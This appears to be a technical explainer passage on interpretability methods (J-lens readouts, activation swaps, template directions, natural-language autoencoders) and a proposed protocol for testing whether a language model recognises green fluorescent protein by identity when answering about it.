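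In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens's readouts are mostly noise, and in the last few they give the next token. Gurnee and colleagues find meaningful content between about 38% and 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5, though people can't interpret some of the readouts even there. A readout is also an unordered list, so it could contain "green", "protein" and "jellyfish" without showing how the model relates them. The lens also has no separate direction for a concept whose name takes several tokens.

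### What the lens shows for GFP

One of the paper's prompts contains the sequence of the fluorescent protein used as the example throughout, which the appendix calls avGFP (*Aequorea victoria* GFP). In Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens gives a coherent series of intermediate concepts, including the protein's function. The researchers compared this with two older methods. The logit lens, which applies the output matrix directly to an intermediate activation, gives mostly noise. The tuned lens, which is trained to predict the model's output, gives the next letter of the sequence.

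Such a readout doesn't show which route the model took. Anthropic describes the readout as the protein's function. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, in a contribution to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), describes it as recognition of GFP's amino-acid string. The two are hard to tell apart for this protein because "fluorescent" is both what GFP does and the second word of its name. The word would therefore be in the readout on both the name route and the family route. On the direct route, it could appear as the answer itself, linked to a familiar run of letters.

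The paper reports no swap for this prompt, so the protein's function could be what Anthropic calls a scoreboard, something the model represents without it affecting the output. The model was predicting more letters at that point, and it may not have used the word "fluorescent" to do so.

A second demonstration hints at what the model recognises. It applied the oracle lens, an extension of the J-lens that produces short phrases, to GFP in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, at the fragment "ft". In the published sequence, F and T are adjacent only once, at residues 8 and 9. If the prompt used that sequence, the model had processed only MSKGEELFT by that point, so anything it recognised came from the famous opening. That would fit recall of a memorised string better than detection of most motifs.

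### Translating activations into text

Other tools describe an activation in ordinary language, which could help with names like "green fluorescent protein". One inserts the activation into a prompt and has the model itself describe it. Another trains a separate model to answer questions about activations. A third, the natural-language autoencoder, jointly trains one model to turn the activation into text and another to reconstruct the activation from that text.

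The description may contain information that the activation does not. A model describing a representation of "fluorescent protein" might write "this is GFP, from a jellyfish", because people write about GFP more than any other fluorescent protein. This would be the worst error for the question of routes, because it would turn evidence for the family route into evidence for the name route. Training the describing and reconstructing models together increases the risk, because the reconstructing model can learn to use invented details. Gurnee and colleagues expect less of this from the oracle lens, which keeps the reconstructing model fixed while the describing model learns. However, its phrases explain only about 31% of the (rescaled) variance in the activations.

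The tools can also give conflicting results. In one transcript, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka at night, and Claude answered in Russian. According to the natural-language autoencoder, the model represented the user as Russian from the start of the prompt. The J-lens readouts contained nothing specifically Russian before the word "vodka". Either the J-lens missed a real representation or the autoencoder described one that wasn't there. Reading more activations would not show which.

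Nanda considers natural-language autoencoders a decent technique but doesn't trust them enough to treat their results as correct answers in cases like this one. For proteins, it makes sense to use them to suggest where an identity might be. A simple check is to run the tool on GFP, DsRed and a shuffled copy of GFP. If it writes "GFP" for all three, the name comes from the tool.

### Swapping the middle step of ordinary questions

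The best evidence that swaps can reveal an intermediate step comes from questions in plain English. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens readout contains "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

On a set of 50 two-step questions, with replacements chosen at random from the same category, swaps succeeded 70% of the time in Opus 4.5, the same rate reported earlier for Sonnet 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5. These rates are a useful reference for proteins because they show that the swap fails about a third of the time even where the model very probably uses an intermediate step. One failure with GFP would therefore be only weak evidence against an identity step.

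A swap might also succeed because the direction for "spider" overlaps with the direction for "8", so that swapping the concept changes the answer directly. To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves and compared the layers at which each swap worked. If the concept swap were only changing the answer directly, both swaps should have worked at the same depth. The concept swap took effect earlier in the network, by a median of about 17%.

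This test did not work when Nanda and two co-workers repeated part of the study on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. Swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy, with pairs such as France and Paris. A model might represent both as a general "Frenchness" plus something that marks a country or a capital, so it could reach "Paris" without first reaching "France". GFP and "jellyfish" could be related in the same way. It is therefore worth running the depth comparison on ordinary questions in the chosen model before trying it on proteins.

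The effect also depends on which part of a concept's representation the researchers swap. For 90 two-step questions, they built a probe for each intermediate concept by averaging activations over prompts that imply the concept in different ways, then subtracting the average for all concepts. They split the probe into a part made up of a few J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part contained only about 10 to 15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. Much of that 28% arose because later layers turned the remainder back into J-lens content. When the researchers prevented this by fixing the J-lens part at its original values, the rate fell to 6%.

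So most of what a model represents about an intermediate concept seems to have little influence on its answers to such questions. A protein probe could therefore detect GFP with near-perfect accuracy by using a part of the representation that the model doesn't use to answer.

### One swap, several questions

An identity step should help answer more than one question. The researchers tested this by applying the same intervention, replacing France with China, to prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. The answers changed to Beijing, Chinese and Asia, as expected if the model uses a single representation of the country for all three questions.

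Across countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials at normal strength and 101 at double strength. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of 48 with numbers. Swaps mostly failed where the original concept was only weakly present in the J-lens, so for proteins the first thing to measure is the strength of "GFP" before the swap. If it is close to zero, the swap has nothing to exchange, and its failure provides no evidence about the route.

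An arithmetic example shows that later steps operate on the swapped value. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Gurnee and colleagues built an attribution graph from J-lens directions and found nodes for 21, 42 and 49. Replacing 42 with 63 made the top answer 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 made it 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. If the swap had only pushed a number towards the output, both swaps would have given the same answer.

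Swapping 4 or 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to take place outside the part of the model that the lens can read. The first half of the protein problem could work the same way, with motifs and fragments combining where the lens can't read them and only the result, "GFP" or "fluorescent", appearing in the readout. Graphs of this kind don't need transcoders, which is an advantage for protein text, but most of the influence on the answer passes through unnamed nodes.

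### Tasks that ignore a swapped concept

A model can use a concept in one task but not in another. For example, the swap from Spanish to French changed the author the model named but not the language in which it continued the passage. This result held across eight passages. When the model had to name the language or use it to find another fact, its answers followed the swap on nearly every trial. Its continuations did not follow the swap, and neither did its detection of a foreign sentence inserted into the passage. "Spanish" appeared about equally often in the readouts for all these tasks.

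In another experiment, the model had to continue text with a fixed line width, which requires counting characters. No numbers appeared in the readouts, and a swap that turned counts in the forties into counts in the sixties didn't change where the lines ended. When the researchers asked the model for the count, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

Gurnee and colleagues describe the tasks unaffected by the swap as automatic, including one-step factual recall. If "GFP" and "fluorescence" appear together thousands of times in a model's training data, the model might get from one to the other automatically, using a representation of GFP that the J-lens doesn't reach. A J-lens swap would then leave "fluorescence" in place, which is also what would happen if the model took the direct route. The question about the animal is a better test, since fewer texts mention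 the animal and the model is less likely to answer automatically. But this is a guess, because the researchers have no rule for predicting which tasks are automatic.

If the swap has no effect, a second attempt should replace more of the activation than the J-lens part. One can average the activations after many sentences that refer to GFP, do the same for DsRed, and add the DsRed average minus the GFP average to the activations in the run on GFP's amino-acid sequence. If this changes the animal the model names when the J-lens swap did not, the model uses a representation of the protein's identity that the J-lens doesn't capture.

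### How the question affects the reading

The question can also determine which concepts appear in the readouts. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 the same passage after two different questions that required the same information. When they asked for the next word, the model predicted a suitable adjective, but "adjective" was not in the readouts. When they asked for the next word's part of speech, "adjective" appeared at three positions in the passage.

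The earlier prompts put the question after the sequence so that the model processes the letters identically for both questions. But the model may then not form "GFP" until it reaches the question, so it is worth looking for the name at the question's tokens as well as at the end of the sequence, and running a second version with the question first.

The prompt must not suggest the answer. In a related experiment, mentioning a concept made it appear in the readouts almost as often as telling the model to concentrate on it. Telling the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was written in Python made "python" much more prominent, but a separate probe for real Python code hardly responded. If a prompt mentions fluorescence in an example, "fluorescent" may appear in the readout because of that example.

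### Directions for names of several tokens

"GFP" may be a single token in some models, but "DsRed" and "aequorin" will usually be split. Swapping only the first token is a poor substitute for swapping the whole name, because "Ds" or "ae" can begin many words. When Gurnee and colleagues tried to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven using the first token of each name, the model's answer about the composer's nationality didn't change.

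It did change, from "Russian" to "German", with directions from what they call the template lens. For each word w, Claude writes short passages that lead up to the word without using it. The researchers average the model's activations at the end of these passages and compute

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

Here μ_w is the average for the word and μ is the average for all words. Σ describes how the activations vary, and dividing by it gives less weight to directions in which they vary a lot anyway. The small constant λ keeps the calculation stable. Swaps with J-lens directions work much less often for longer names, but the success rate with templates stays about the same.

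A template direction for GFP would partly represent fluorescent proteins in general, because most passages that lead up to "GFP" mention fluorescence or microscopes. Subtracting the average for other fluorescent proteins, instead of the average for all words, should remove most of this. The passages also shouldn't mention jellyfish, or the swap will insert the answer along with the protein's identity. The template lens tends to show the answer too early anyway, so the depth comparison is even more important here.

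This approach is especially useful for proteins because the passages contain prose and no amino-acid letters. If a direction found in the passages changes the model's answer to a question about a raw sequence, the model must represent the protein in a similar way in both cases. A feature that responds only to the chunk MSKGEELFTG could not produce that result.

### A swap protocol for proteins

The following protocol is a proposal that combines the methods above.

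1. **Choose the proteins.** Use only proteins that pass the recognition test.
2. **Calibrate the method.** Run the swap on ordinary two-step questions in the same model. If it rarely works there, it can't decide anything about proteins.
3. **Find the directions.** Derive them from prose, then check that the direction for GFP is active on GFP's sequence and inactive on a shuffled copy.
4. **Make the swap.** Apply it at all token positions in the middle layers, and use exactly the same swap for the function question and the animal question.
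5. **Compare it with the total effect.** Run the model on the other protein's real sequence to see how far the margin could move.
6. **Swap the answers.** Replace "jellyfish" with "coral" directly and check that the protein swap takes effect in earlier layers.
7. **Reverse it.** Write GFP's identity into the run on the other protein.

The second step is fairly easy because the *jacobian lens* collection on Hugging Face has ready-made lenses for several open models. *J-Space* uses the one for Gemma 3 4B. For a prompt about the animal that spins webs, the lens's top word is "spiders" in layers 22 to 24 of 34. Transcoders also exist for the Gemma 3 models, so a researcher could build the graph and test it in the same model, if that model recognises any proteins.

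DsRed and aequorin are the best replacements for GFP because each differs from it in one respect. DsRed comes from a different animal, and aequorin has a different function, since it produces light itself instead of fluorescing. Every prompt in the table contains GFP's sequence, and the normal answers are "fluorescence" and "jellyfish".

| Route | GFP swapped for DsRed | GFP swapped for aequorin | "Fluorescent protein" swapped for "hormone" |
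|---|---|---|---|
| Name route | Fluorescence; coral | Bioluminescence; jellyfish | Jellyfish stays; the function changes only if the model gets it from the class |
| Family route | No change | No change | Function of a hormone; the animal may become "human" |
| Direct route | No change | No change | No change |
| Name and direct routes in parallel | Fluorescence; "coral" gains but may not win | "Bioluminescence" gains but may not win; jellyfish | Little change |
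| Name after the answer | No change, except in the name given later | No change, except in the name given later | Depends on the route to the answer |

If one swap changes only the animal in the model's answer and the other changes only the function, general damage to the model is very unlikely to be the cause. Swapping GFP for human insulin would be less convincing, since a damaged model also tends to output "human".

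The direct route and the case in the last row of the table predict the same answers for both protein swaps. Asking the model for the protein's name afterwards can distinguish them, but only if the direction for GFP is active. If it is active and the swap changes the name but neither property, the model has recognised the protein without using that recognition to answer the questions about its properties.

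### Controls and damage

Any large enough change to the activations will alter the answer, so the usual control is to add a random direction of the same length and check that "coral" doesn't become more likely. This control is weak for J-lens directions. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the middle layers, the next MLP amplifies J-lens directions about ten times as strongly as random ones, so a random change of equal length affects the rest of the network much less.

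A better control uses the direction for another concept of the same kind. In one experiment, the model had to name any country except the one a sentence implied. Suppressing the implied country's direction in the early middle layers made the model about five times as likely to name that country by mistake. Suppressing another country's direction by the same amount had a much smaller effect. For proteins, one could swap the haemoglobin direction for the insulin direction in a prompt containing GFP's sequence. Neither direction should be active, so the answer should stay the same. If "coral" becomes more likely anyway, the model is reacting to the disturbance itself.

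Doubling the strength of the intervention made more of the 192 swaps succeed, but a direction is only an estimate of the real concept, and Nanda points out that a stronger intervention also magnifies any error in that estimate. Partly for this reason, he expects the lens to be better at generating hypotheses than at confirming them. The same concern applies to the interventions on the Dallas question, which set features to −2 times their normal value.

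It helps to increase the strength of the swap gradually and to measure, at each step, the model's performance on unrelated questions and its prediction of the next residue when continuing GFP's sequence. If the model answers "coral" but still continues with GFP's letters, the swap has changed the identity without disrupting how the model processes the sequence, much as the model kept writing Spanish after the swap to French. If the model answers "coral" only at a strength that also ruins unrelated answers, the result should not count.

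### Backup paths

The opposite error is also possible, because the answer may stay the same after the swap even when the model uses the identity step. GFP's amino-acid sequence is still in the prompt, and attention can carry information from it to any later position. If the researcher changes the identity only at the end of the sequence, later layers may recognise GFP again and restore the original identity.

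To detect whether the model rebuilds the original concept after the swap, one can read the following layers with the J-lens and check whether "GFP" returns. If it does, the remedy is to hold the relevant amounts fixed at every layer and position so that the model can't rebuild the concept. This reduced the 28% to 6% in the two-step experiment.

Sometimes a different route takes over. Suppose the name route and the direct route can each produce "jellyfish" on their own, and the margin stays at 4.0 as long as either of them works. Changing only the identity then leaves the margin at 4.0, and so does changing only the letters. The calculation gives

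indirect = 4.0 − 4.0 = 0

direct = 4.0 − 4.0 = 0

interaction = 6.0 − 0 − 0 = 6.0

Someone who measured only the indirect effect would wrongly conclude that the identity plays no part. All four combinations of letters and identity are worth running because without them the large interaction would be missed. The 0.3 in the first example may be a mild case of the same thing.

Weakening the direct route first can expose a hidden name route. Removing GFP's first 30 residues might do this, if the model can still name the protein from the rest. If the swap has no effect on the full sequence but changes the answer from "jellyfish" to "coral" on the shortened one, the model can use an identity step but normally doesn't need it because of the famous opening.
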